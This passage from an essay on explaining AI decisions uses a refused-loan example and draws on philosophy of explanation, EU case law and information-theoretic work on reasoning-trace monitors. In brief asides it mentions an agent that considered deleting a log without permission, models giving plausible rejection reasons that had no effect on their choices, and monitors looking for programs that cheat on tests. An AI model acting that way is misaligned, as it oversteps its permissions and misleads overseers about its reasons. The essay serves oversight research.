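The duality holds only if the question is why the model didn't reach any other decision. If an applicant asks specifically why the model didn't approve the loan, there is only one smallest change, {income, missed payments}. Its minimal hitting sets are {income} and {missed payments}. Either fact alone guarantees that the model won't approve the loan, but neither guarantees a refusal, so they explain a different event from the refusal.

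### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people may learn about automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that the company hadn't provided it. An expert appointed by another court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have earned the same value.

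According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. It also said that handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, which rules out the most in-depth approach. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

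"Could be appropriate" is weaker than a requirement, and it doesn't specify which differences a company should describe. The bank might tell our applicant that the model would have approved the loan with an income of 30,000 and at most one missed payment. That counterfactual is correct, but it restates the bank's original account and still doesn't mention the postcode.

### Who chooses the change?

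Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a counterfactual changes someone's race, race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. An auditor who saw only the counterfactuals for white students would have found no sign of bias.

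A rule that the bank must report the nearest change would still give the bank some control over which change it reports. Suppose that the median absolute deviation is 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Our applicant would need 5,000 more income and two fewer missed payments, a distance of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The formula can't measure the distance from a listed postcode to an unlisted one, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is normally zero for a yes-or-no feature. The bank therefore has to choose that distance itself. If it chooses one above 2.5, the change to income and missed payments becomes the nearest.

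Choosing a scale is a problem for ordinary numbers too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for the applicant. The lender also chooses which outcome the explanation aims for, so it could tell applicants how to get whichever interest rate earns it the most.

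An explainer can avoid scales by counting how many features change, but then several changed inputs can tie for nearest. When Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva listed all the nearest changed inputs for their tree-based models, the median decision had 19 and one had 17,697. These figures exclude 428 decisions for which the program ran out of time. They also tried an implementation of the optimisation method on the same models. It changed a median of 16 features, although changing one was typically enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since that method minimises the weighted size of the change, not the number of features, but 16 changes is still a long list.

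Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and others have proposed tools that let people try out changes themselves. Barocas and colleagues reply that enough of these answers would reveal the model, so companies would resist. This is a serious obstacle for applicants but less so for regulators, since the GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need from a company. A regulator can also ask directly what would have happened at a different address, rather than leave the bank to choose which counterfactuals to give, but it must first suspect that the postcode matters.

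### When one change is not enough

In a listed postcode, the low income and the missed payments are each enough for a refusal, so correcting only one would still leave the application refused. If a factor matters only when changing it would change the decision, neither mattered, which can't be right. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Woodward limited his 1997 essay to general patterns partly to avoid the difficulty these cases create for explanations of single events.

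The obvious reply is to look at joint changes as well. Changing income alone has no effect, but income belongs to the smallest change {income, missed payments}. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general result that a feature is in some sufficient reason if and only if it is in some smallest change. A complete list of smallest changes therefore includes every feature found in a sufficient reason.

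Testing one feature at a time misses such factors because it finds only those that appear in every sufficient reason, such as the postcode. Testing combinations is much more work, because ten features have 1,023 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Programs that reason about a model's structure can avoid trying them all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues listed every smallest change for tree-based models on six datasets. The average decision had two such changes on a lending dataset and 67 on a dataset called German. Two changes make a short account, but someone would have to select from a list of 67.

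### Changing one fact often changes others

A counterfactual explanation assumes that everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues object that this is rarely true of people's lives. They describe a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. One applicant, who may not know that length of employment counts, is told that a higher income would have been enough. The applicant takes a better-paid job and is refused again, because the new job resets the length of employment. Another applicant waits for a raise and qualifies with a smaller one than the explanation specified, because time in the job has also increased.

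The applicant can also overshoot, since a model might favour people with two to four years in their job but not those with five. The model might also change before the applicant has had time to act. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter's group has proposed treating the explanation as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even if it had since changed the model.

The objection is weaker when the reader is an auditor. Editing the income field in a copy of the application affects the model's decision only through income, so it is an intervention in Woodward's sense. Getting a new job isn't such an intervention, because it also affects the decision through length of employment. An auditor can therefore rely on edited applications to learn how the model works, but not to learn how the bank treats people who change jobs. Some edited applications also describe people who don't exist,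 such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva partly solve this by stating the change together with the facts that must stay the same. Let *x* be the original input, *G* the features to change, *y* their new values and *D* the features to keep. Their explanation guarantees that *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for every input *x′* that has the new values on *G* and the original values on *D*, whatever its other features are. The lender in the previous example would have to say "earn more, and keep your present length of employment". In our loan case, *D* can be empty because the model approves the applicant at any address if their income is 30,000 and they have missed at most one payment.

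Such an account is deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, since it covers a whole range of inputs while an ordinary counterfactual covers only one, but it is also longer. For the tree-based models, including the features that must stay the same raised the average total from two features to about ten, slightly more than in a sufficient reason. For the neural networks, the total was about 23, and in a fifth of cases the guarantee still covered only a single input. A refinement cut that share to 12%. Counterfactuals are therefore short mostly because they leave out what must stay the same. That omission may be acceptable for an auditor who can rerun the model, but it is risky for an applicant who can't.

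### Small changes to a text

A small change to a prompt is harder to define. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method that explained why a program had labeled a web page "adult". The method removed words from the page until the label changed. It could not easily be extended to adding words, and almost anything can be added to a prompt.

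The search for a nearest input can fail badly on images. Programs can find changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier give the image a completely different label. By a simple measure of distance, the altered images are excellent counterfactuals, but they tell a person almost nothing about why the classifier chose the original label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this happens because the altered images are slightly unlike any real image. They concluded in 2017 that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for such data without further research.

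Language models add another complication because they usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Woodward's theory can handle this because a cause only has to change the probability of its effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An overseer can therefore choose a fact to change instead of looking for the nearest prompt. To find out whether a leaked answer key influenced a model, the overseer can remove the key, word the rest of the prompt in several ways, run each version many times with and without the key, and compare how often the model gives the leaked answer. This comparison would also show how many of the answers in Young's study were not due to the hint.

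The same approach could work for the agent that lacked permission to delete the log. An engineer could copy the whole environment, grant the permission and see what the agent does. That would take a lot of time and computing for a long task, and the engineer would first have to think of trying it. A record that the agent had considered deleting the log would give the engineer a reason to try the experiment, but the agent's report of its mistake does not.

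## The case for stating the rejected options

On one view, an account of a decision most needs to keep the rejected options, such as the AI agent's abandoned idea of deleting the log. This view starts from the observation that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which they often don't mention.

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Philosophers call the alternative in such a question the foil, and several, including Bas van Fraassen, have built theories of explanation around it.

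### Lipton's difference condition

The foil affects which of an outcome's causes are worth reporting. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton imagines a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to store food may explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

David Lewis proposed that we explain why *P* happened rather than *Q* by giving a cause of *P* that would not have been a cause of *Q* if *Q* had happened. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

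Under Lipton's own rule, the difference condition, an explanation must name something that caused *P*, and no corresponding event may have occurred among those that led to *Q* not happening. An invitation from Monash meets the condition only if Oxford sent none. The rule resembles a controlled experiment, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. If Smith has paresis, a complication of syphilis, and Jones does not, it is enough to say that only Smith had syphilis.

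Unlike a sufficient reason, this answer doesn't guarantee the outcome, since most people with syphilis never develop paresis. Lipton calls it "sufficiency on the cheap". The explainer can leave out everything the two cases share, even without knowing all of it. He also gives a practical reason to prefer such answers. A full explanation of why a car is belching black smoke would include many causes the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of those might stop the car. An explanation of why it is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the fault.

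The condition doesn't fit every case. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, points out that a coin's heavy bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, although no corresponding event is missing. He proposes that the cause must make the actual outcome more probable than the foil. This matters for language models, which usually choose words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses applicants like ours 30% of the time and refers them to a loan officer 70% of the time. If it refuses one, its tendencies do not explain, by Sober's criterion, why it refused rather than referred, so an honest account would give the two percentages.

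### Miller's formal version

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned Lipton's condition into a mathematical definition. He describes a system as a set of variables, with equations that determine some of them from others. Suppose the system produced *P* and the questioner expected *Q*. Let *X* be some of the variables, *x* their actual values and *y* a set of other values. The pair (*X* = *x*, *X* = *y*) is a contrastive cause if:

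1. *X* = *x* is part of a cause of *P*;
2. *Q* did not happen;
3. in some situation that the equations allow, *X* = *y* would be part of a cause of *Q*;
4. *x* and *y* have no values in common;
5. no larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders in pictures by their features. Under its simple rules, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If the program labels a picture "bee" rather than "fly", the explanation is the stinger and the four wings. The six legs also helped cause the label, but the fourth condition excludes them from the explanation.

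Miller calls a question counterfactual if it compares what happened with something that didn't, as in "why a bee rather than a fly?" A bi-factual question compares two things that happened, as in "why did the program label this picture a bee but that one a fly?" He mentions clinicians using an AI diagnostic system who wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses. Bi-factual questions are useful to overseers who have records of past decisions but can't run the model themselves.

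### The refused loan, with different foils

Our applicant has a low income, three missed payments and a listed postcode. Each type of question can lead to either explanation, depending on the comparison.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse the loan rather than approve it? | Income and missed payments |
| Why did the model refuse the loan rather than refer it? | Postcode |
| Why did it refuse this applicant but approve a neighbour with a good income and a clean record? | Income and missed payments |
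| Why did it refuse this applicant but refer someone elsewhere with the same income and record? | Postcode |

The bank's account therefore answers the question that applicants, who wanted approval, are most likely to ask. Someone would have to ask about referral to learn about the postcode, and an applicant may not know that the model can refer cases.

The two answers about this applicant alone are the smallest changes that would undo the refusal, sorted by the outcome each would produce. The foil adds a better way to choose between them than a measure of distance, which the bank could adjust to suit itself. The loan model has only three outcomes, so an overseer can ask about both of the others. A rule requiring every account to explain why the system reached none of its other possible outcomes would have exposed the postcode even if no one had suspected it.

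### When nobody names the foil

People are fairly good at guessing which alternative a questioner has in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg showed about 200 people 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose which of three options someone asking "why?" probably meant. Their choices closely matched what another group thought could have happened instead (a correlation of 0.82), and less closely matched what people had expected beforehand (0.58).

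Four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small models in 6 and 5. Random guessing would average 5. Newer models may do better, but an overseer who only asks a model "why?" may get a good answer to a different question from the one they meant.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) offers a remedy for agents whose goals and plans are explicit. If the questioner names no foil, the explanation covers every valid foil and includes every factor that appears in any of the answers. For the loan, those would be income, missed payments and postcode. Deciding which foils are valid is difficult. Intuitively, a foil is valid if it could have happened, but the paper doesn't apply this definition directly because a full check would mean exploring the agent's possible courses of action. For an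 agent with a web browser and a command line, that search would never finish.

### Three meanings of "rejected option"

People use "rejected option" for three different things, which leave different evidence:

- A foil is an alternative that the overseer supplies. The system need not have considered it, and Miller's definition requires only that the system could have produced it. Neither a trace nor a log has to mention it, because the overseer can find the answer by analysing the model or running it again.
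- A weighed option is one that the system compared with the action it took. The reasoning trace may mention it. A log of actions alone will not, because the system never carried it out.
- An unweighed option was available, but the system never considered it. An overseer can find it only by comparing the record with a list of what the system could have done, such as its tools, permissions and possible outcomes.

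In the log case, the agent considered deletion but may not have considered asking a person how to handle the mistake.

A network need not contain a list of options. The loan model checks its rules in order and stops at the first that applies, so it never compares refusal with referral. A language model scores every possible next token, but a plan usually takes many tokens to describe, and very different plans can begin with the same word. The network may never represent two complete plans at the same time.

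An overseer can still ask why such a network produced one output rather than a chosen alternative. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) examines models that turn speech into text, including one that translated "curious" with the feminine *curiosa* rather than the masculine *curioso*. A standard attribution highlights the parts of the recording that mattered for producing the word at all. The paper's contrastive method is designed to find what favoured the feminine form over the masculine. The researchers supplied the masculine form themselves, so the method doesn't depend on the model having considered it.

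It is harder to establish which options the model weighed. A model can write about an alternative that had no influence on its decision, or reject one without mentioning it. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that even when the trace discusses alternatives, someone has to work out what they were and how the model judged them before assessing the choice. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agent logs need to record interactions with the model, tool use and messages between agents. These records don't list the options, although the interactions may include reasoning that mentions some.

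Engineers can build systems that keep a list of rejected options. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control system that ranks several candidates for a task and records why it rejected each one it didn't choose. Its developers compared this record with the log of an ordinary checker, which receives one proposal and either admits or rejects it. The record contained answers to all six of their test questions, while the ordinary log contained answers to two. The developers wrote the questions themselves, so the score mainly confirms that the record contains what they designed it to contain. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a supervising agent that logs every proposal it declines, along with the rule that the proposal would have broken. Such records can include every option that the choosing program rejected, but not options that a language model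 dropped before it proposed anything.

### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

Answers to "why A rather than B?" can be one-sided. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls them persuasive because they give only the evidence for the system's choice and against the alternatives. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

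Miller proposes that decision support should work like Prudence and offer evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of a single recommendation. His example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor choose which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, it might list the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version of such a tool, and Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that the approach made people's decisions more accurate. Miller also wants the decision-maker to record which options they did not choose and why.

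Most of this evidence is about the patient, not about how the system works. It helps an overseer judge whether an answer is right, but it would do little for one who suspects the system of misconduct. This kind of evidence could still have helped with the loan, because a loan officer who saw the evidence for refusing, referring and approving side by side would have noticed that an address was the only reason to refuse rather than refer.

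The main drawback is the attention required. A doctor comparing every pair of seven diagnoses must make 21 comparisons. If the tool shortens the list to three, only three comparisons are needed, but the doctor then depends on the tool not to filter out the right diagnosis. Miller accepts that his approach demands more thought than a recommendation does, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. That rules out most of the steps an AI agent takes, since an overseer could not weigh several hypotheses for each of a thousand commands.

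### The airbag case

Courts have dealt with decision-makers who ignored an obvious alternative. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation issued a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Officials expected about 60% of cars to have airbags, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars. People could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided that the rule might do little for safety and withdrew it.

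In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White held for the Supreme Court that the agency's withdrawal of the rule was arbitrary. The agency's reasons counted against detachable belts, but not against requiring airbags in every car. The agency still regarded airbags as effective, yet its statement did not contain one sentence about an airbags-only rule. The Court sent the matter back for further consideration, and the agency could withdraw the rule again if it could explain why.

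In Lipton's terms, the agency had explained why it withdrew the rule rather than keeping it unchanged, but not why it did so rather than requiring airbags. Similarly, the bank's account does not explain why referral was not chosen.

White did not require agencies to consider every conceivable alternative. Airbags mattered because the existing rule already allowed them and the agency had found that they worked. A similar standard for AI could cover any outcome in the system's rules, including referral, and any action its instructions recommend. Khalifa's suggestion in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* would add a few more options. He treats a why-question as a challenge, and the foil as something the other person could and should have done. If Tim asks his roommate John why he left the dishes dirty, Tim implies that John could have washed them or swapped chores. For an AI agent,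 the obvious foils of this kind are asking permission, handing the case to a person and stopping.

The Court also refused to consider objections to airbags that lawyers first raised during the case, because the agency hadn't given them when it made its decision. By that standard, an explanation that a model writes after someone questions its decision should count for little. But the Court was asking whether the agency's stated reasons justified its decision, not whether they had produced it. An agency with a hidden motive might have satisfied the Court by adding a well-argued paragraph about airbags. An overseer looking for misconduct can't accept a well-argued justification from a model unless the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

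### Invented and weak alternatives

If accounts have to include rejected options, a model can make them up. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open-weight models a question and short profiles of several possible answers. In a pilot, the models explained what was wrong with a rejected candidate in 21% of cases without prompting and in 73% when asked, but their accuracy stayed the same. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

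Rastogi then tested whether the other complaints had influenced the choice. One model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When he added a sentence with that fact to the profile, the model switched to that film. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. He tested three models with four options each. In cases where only one of the two sentences made the model switch, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. He found no significant difference with three other models, or when the original three had six options.

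His strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the profile of a rejected candidate the model had mentioned than when he added it to the profile of one it hadn't. Perhaps models tend to name the candidates they came closest to choosing, but a small check on one model did not support this. The experiments are limited evidence about today's much larger models, but they show that a specific, plausible reason for rejecting an option may have had no effect on the choice.

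An explainer can also pick weak alternatives. The bank could truthfully report that it had decided against lending the applicant twice as much, which would make the refusal look moderate and leave out the referral. The best protection is for the overseer to choose the alternatives, or to take them from the system's code and permissions rather than from the system's own account. This works well for the loan model, which has only three outcomes, but less well for an agent that can write and run any program, because nobody can list everything it might have done.

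When such an agent mentions an option it rejected, an engineer can use that to design an experiment, even if the agent's stated reason for the rejection is unreliable. If the agent never considered the option, the engineer loses only the time and computing spent on the experiment.

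## The case for letting the overseer's task fix the content

When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant, a loan officer and a regulator may all ask why, and each needs a different answer. The applicant wants to know how to get a loan next time, the officer wants to know whether to overrule the model, and the regulator wants to know whether the bank is discriminating. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that no kind of content belongs in every explanation. They think an explanation should include decisive factors, counterfactuals or rejected options only when these help with the task at hand, because otherwise they just take up the overseer's time.

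### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of the question don't settle what the person is asking. The context has to supply three things:

- the topic *P*, which is the statement to be explained;
- the contrast class *X*, which contains the topic and the alternatives to it (the foils);
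- the relevance relation *R*, which is the sort of reason the person wants, such as a motive, a function or the events that led up to *P*.

A statement *A* answers the question if *P* is true, the other members of *X* are false, *A* is true, and *A* is the sort of reason that *R* specifies.

The relevance relation can change the answer even when the topic and the alternatives stay the same. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks his son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" would normally be a cheeky reply, since the father wants to hear that they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is the right reply.

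David Lewis thought that a complete explanation would give an event's whole causal history. Van Fraassen denies that even an all-knowing being would have such an explanation. The being would have the information to answer any why-question, but that information explains nothing until there is a question. By the same reasoning, a full printout of a model's internal numbers is only raw material for explanations.

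In *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, Kitcher and Salmon pose a dilemma for van Fraassen. If any relation can count as relevance, almost any truth explains almost any other in some context. If he restricts the relation to prevent this, he must admit that good theories have an objective merit besides fitting what we observe, which his philosophy of science denies. He does impose one restriction, that context may choose only among factors that science already counts as relevant.

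Overseers can accept that restriction without worrying about the rest of his philosophy. They can insist that every stated reason be a real cause of the decision, and let the context determine which causes to state. Without a rule like this, the bank could adopt "reasons that sound respectable" as its relevance relation and never mention the postcode.

Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell good answers from bad ones. He would ask how probable the answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the third test with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to departments that admitted few people. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected her until we learn that she applied to history, where men and women had about the same chance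 of admission. He doubts that combining these tests into a single score is worthwhile.

### What the asker already knows

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a mathematical definition that depends on the asker's knowledge. Let *K* be the set of situations that the asker considers possible. A fact explains an outcome relative to *K* if:

1. the outcome happens in every situation in *K*, so the asker takes it as established;
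2. in every situation in *K* where the fact is true, it is a cause of the outcome;
3. no part of the fact would do by itself;
4. the fact is true in some of these situations and false in others, so the asker doesn't already know it.

Suppose someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If they already know that asbestos causes cancer, the explanation is that he worked with asbestos for years. If they know about his job but not about the danger of asbestos, they need to hear that asbestos causes cancer. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include information about how causes work.

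By this standard, the bank's account, "income too low, payments missed", gives a loan officer who knows the model's three rules exactly what she lacks. When she hears of a refusal, she can infer that the applicant lives in a listed postcode, because the model refuses nobody else, so the fourth condition excludes the postcode. The third condition would even remove one of the account's two facts, since Halpern and Pearl count each as a cause although the other would have been enough without it. But a regulator who has never seen the rules can't infer the postcode, so the same account is seriously misleading to them.

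Halpern and Pearl also measure how good a partial explanation is. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and someone says that she went to the Canary Islands. That isn't a full explanation, because the islands may have been cloudy and she may have used a tanning salon. If, given the tan and the trip, the asker thinks it 90% likely that the islands were sunny, the trip is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. In general, let *K′* be *K* without the situations in which the fact is true but doesn't cause the outcome. Then

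goodness = Pr(*K′* | the fact is true).

A trivial explanation can score well on this measure. If an asker thinks there is a slight chance that a forest fire burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen has a goodness close to 1. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a second measure, explanatory power, which uses the same formula but with the asker's probabilities from before they learned of the outcome. Oxygen then scores close to zero, since forests surrounded by oxygen rarely burn. Woodward's falling barometer has no explanatory power, because it never causes the storm.

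For the officer who knows the rules, "low income" has a goodness of 1. But if only one low-income applicant in ten lives in a listed postcode, its power is 0.1, because she would not have expected a refusal from the income alone. More powerful explanations tend to be more specific, and therefore less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl offer no rule for weighing an explanation's power against its likelihood of being true.

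### Explanations that help the listener act

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, think that such trade-offs depend on what the listener is going to do. They object to Halpern and Pearl's requirement that explanations be minimal. In their example, Bob finds his milk gone and asks why, so that he can confront whoever drank it. If Charlie and Dana each drank some, the helpful answer names both, although either name alone would meet Halpern and Pearl's other conditions.

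In their model, the listener has a set of possible actions and a reward for each action in each situation. An explanation is as good as the improvement it makes to the listener's expected reward:

goodness of *m* = Σₐ π(*a* | *m*) *R*(*a*) − Σₐ π(*a*) *R*(*a*),

where π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener takes action *a* after hearing the explanation *m*, π(*a*) is the probability without it, and *R*(*a*) is the reward in the situation as it really is. The result can be negative, in which case silence would have been better.

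Two explanations can contain the same amount of information but differ in this value. A house burned down because it had a thatched roof and because there was a drought. Bob lives nearby and is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. He thinks it equally likely that the fire needed only the roof, only the drought, either one, or both. Hearing about the roof rules out one of these four possibilities, and so does hearing about the drought, but only the roof explanation bears on his decision.

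The effect is weaker than it looks with the rewards that Harding and colleagues chose. A perfectly rational Bob would replace his roof whichever cause he heard about, so the explanation helps only a Bob who sometimes picks the worse option. If keeping a safe roof were worth three times as much to him, the explanation would matter to a rational Bob too, because he would keep the thatch if he heard only about the drought.

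The model also accounts for the effort of giving and understanding an explanation, so a longer explanation is better only if what it adds is worth the extra effort. It also accounts for what listeners infer from omissions. Suppose Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week and now arrives late to meet him. If Alice tells Bob that Charlie is cross because Bob was late, Bob can infer that the birthday is not the problem, since Alice would have mentioned it.

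That inference is safe only because Alice wants Bob to do well, which the model assumes of every explainer. A bank defending its lending policy, or an AI system with something to hide, may not want its overseer to do well. The theory describes what a helpful explanation would contain, so an overseer can use it to decide what to demand, but not to interpret what an unhelpful explainer leaves out.

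### What an account is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the standard economic theory of information to explanations of AI models. They start by specifying the task, which means the actions open to the user, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of a piece of information *V* is the gain it allows to the best possible user:

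value of *V* = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*]] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

The first term is the expected result of choosing the best action after seeing *V*, and the second is the result of the best single policy without seeing *V*.

Suppose an overseer must approve or block each action an AI agent proposes, and one action in ten is unsafe. Approving an unsafe action incurs a loss of 10, and blocking a safe one incurs a loss of 1. With no information, approving everything gives an average loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 per action, and blocking everything gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The overseer therefore does best by blocking everything, which makes the agent useless.

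Now suppose the overseer receives an account of each decision, and a warning sign, such as a mention of bypassing a permission check, appears in 80% of accounts of unsafe actions and 10% of accounts of safe ones. Out of 100 actions, we would expect the following:

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | Cost of approving all | Cost of blocking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 8 | 9 | 80 | 9 |
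| No warning sign | 2 | 81 | 20 | 81 |

The overseer should block the 17 actions with the sign and approve the other 83. The loss is then 9 + 20 = 29 per 100 actions, or 0.29 per action, so the account reduces the loss by 0.9 − 0.29 = 0.61 per action.

An account that always reads "I ran this command because the task required it" is useless to the overseer, even if it is true every time and names a decisive factor. Because the wording is the same for safe and unsafe actions, the overseer can do no better than block everything.

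The account's value also depends on the stakes. If the loss from approving an unsafe action is 100 instead of 10, approving the group without a warning sign would lead to a loss of 200, because it contains two unsafe actions, while blocking the group would lead to a loss of 81. The overseer should then block everything again, and the account's value falls from 0.61 to zero, although neither the agent nor the account has changed.

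A different account might suit the higher stakes. Suppose its warning sign appears for every unsafe action but also for half of the safe ones. In every 100 actions, an overseer who uses it blocks 45 safe ones, an average loss of 0.45 per action regardless of how large the loss from an unsafe action is. This is worse than the first account's 0.29 at the original stakes, but the second account becomes better once the loss from an unsafe action rises above 18.

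In the statistician David Blackwell's sense, one source of information is better than another if it is worth more on every possible decision problem. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a way to test for this by trying every level of suspicion at which a decision-maker might switch from one action to the other. By this test, neither of our two accounts is better than the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) considers a medical setting where doctors intervene at different thresholds, and reaches the general conclusion that no ranking holds in every context unless one source is better in Blackwell's sense. This is the most precise argument for the task-based view, because it applies even when both accounts are true and everyone uses them perfectly.

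### The best possible user and real ones

In the example, the overseer has only the account to go on. Guo and colleagues prove that if a perfectly rational user has the model's inputs and its prediction, an explanation computed from them adds no value, because the user could have worked out whatever it reveals. Explanations of this kind therefore help only because people can't extract everything in the data. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that people may misread information or give it too much or too little weight, so they often get less than its full value.

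Guo and colleagues therefore also measure the gain to actual users, which can lead to a different choice of how much content to include. In one test, they trained two small models, one of which had seen toxic comments in training, and asked Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human auditor, to tell which was which. The explanations it received listed between one and five of the most important features active inside the model. For the best possible user, the value stopped rising after three features. The simulated auditor gained nothing from explanations with one or two features, and about 2, 3 and 4 percentage points of accuracy from those with three, four and five. Leaving out the fourth and fifth features as redundant would have withheld information this auditor could use.

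An account can pass a test of usefulness without explaining anything, though. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that an attribution method picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. The random highlights helped, but they contained no information about why the model reached its verdict. An overseer who needs to know what the model did must therefore test for that directly.

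### Information in a reasoning trace

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply similar mathematics to monitors that read a model's reasoning. They use four variables:

- *X* is the prompt;
- *Z* is the reasoning trace, which the model writes in response to the prompt;
- *O* is the output, which depends on the prompt and the trace;
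- *Y* is the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and it depends on the output and possibly the prompt.

Their main tool is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the amount that the trace reveals about the property to someone who already has the prompt. Anwar and colleagues define the uplift from a trace as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt. They prove that

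0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)),

so a trace that reveals nothing about the property can't help to detect it.

It might seem that a trace closely connected to the output must be useful to a monitor, but the information can be about the wrong thing. The total splits into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

The first part is what the trace reveals about the property, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the output. Suppose a model writes one of four equally likely programs, one for each combination of solving the problem or cheating and using a loop or recursion. A trace that reveals only that the program will use a loop halves the possibilities, so it gives one bit of information about the output but none about cheating. Even a perfectly faithful record of how the model chose the loop would be worthless to a monitor looking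 for cheating.

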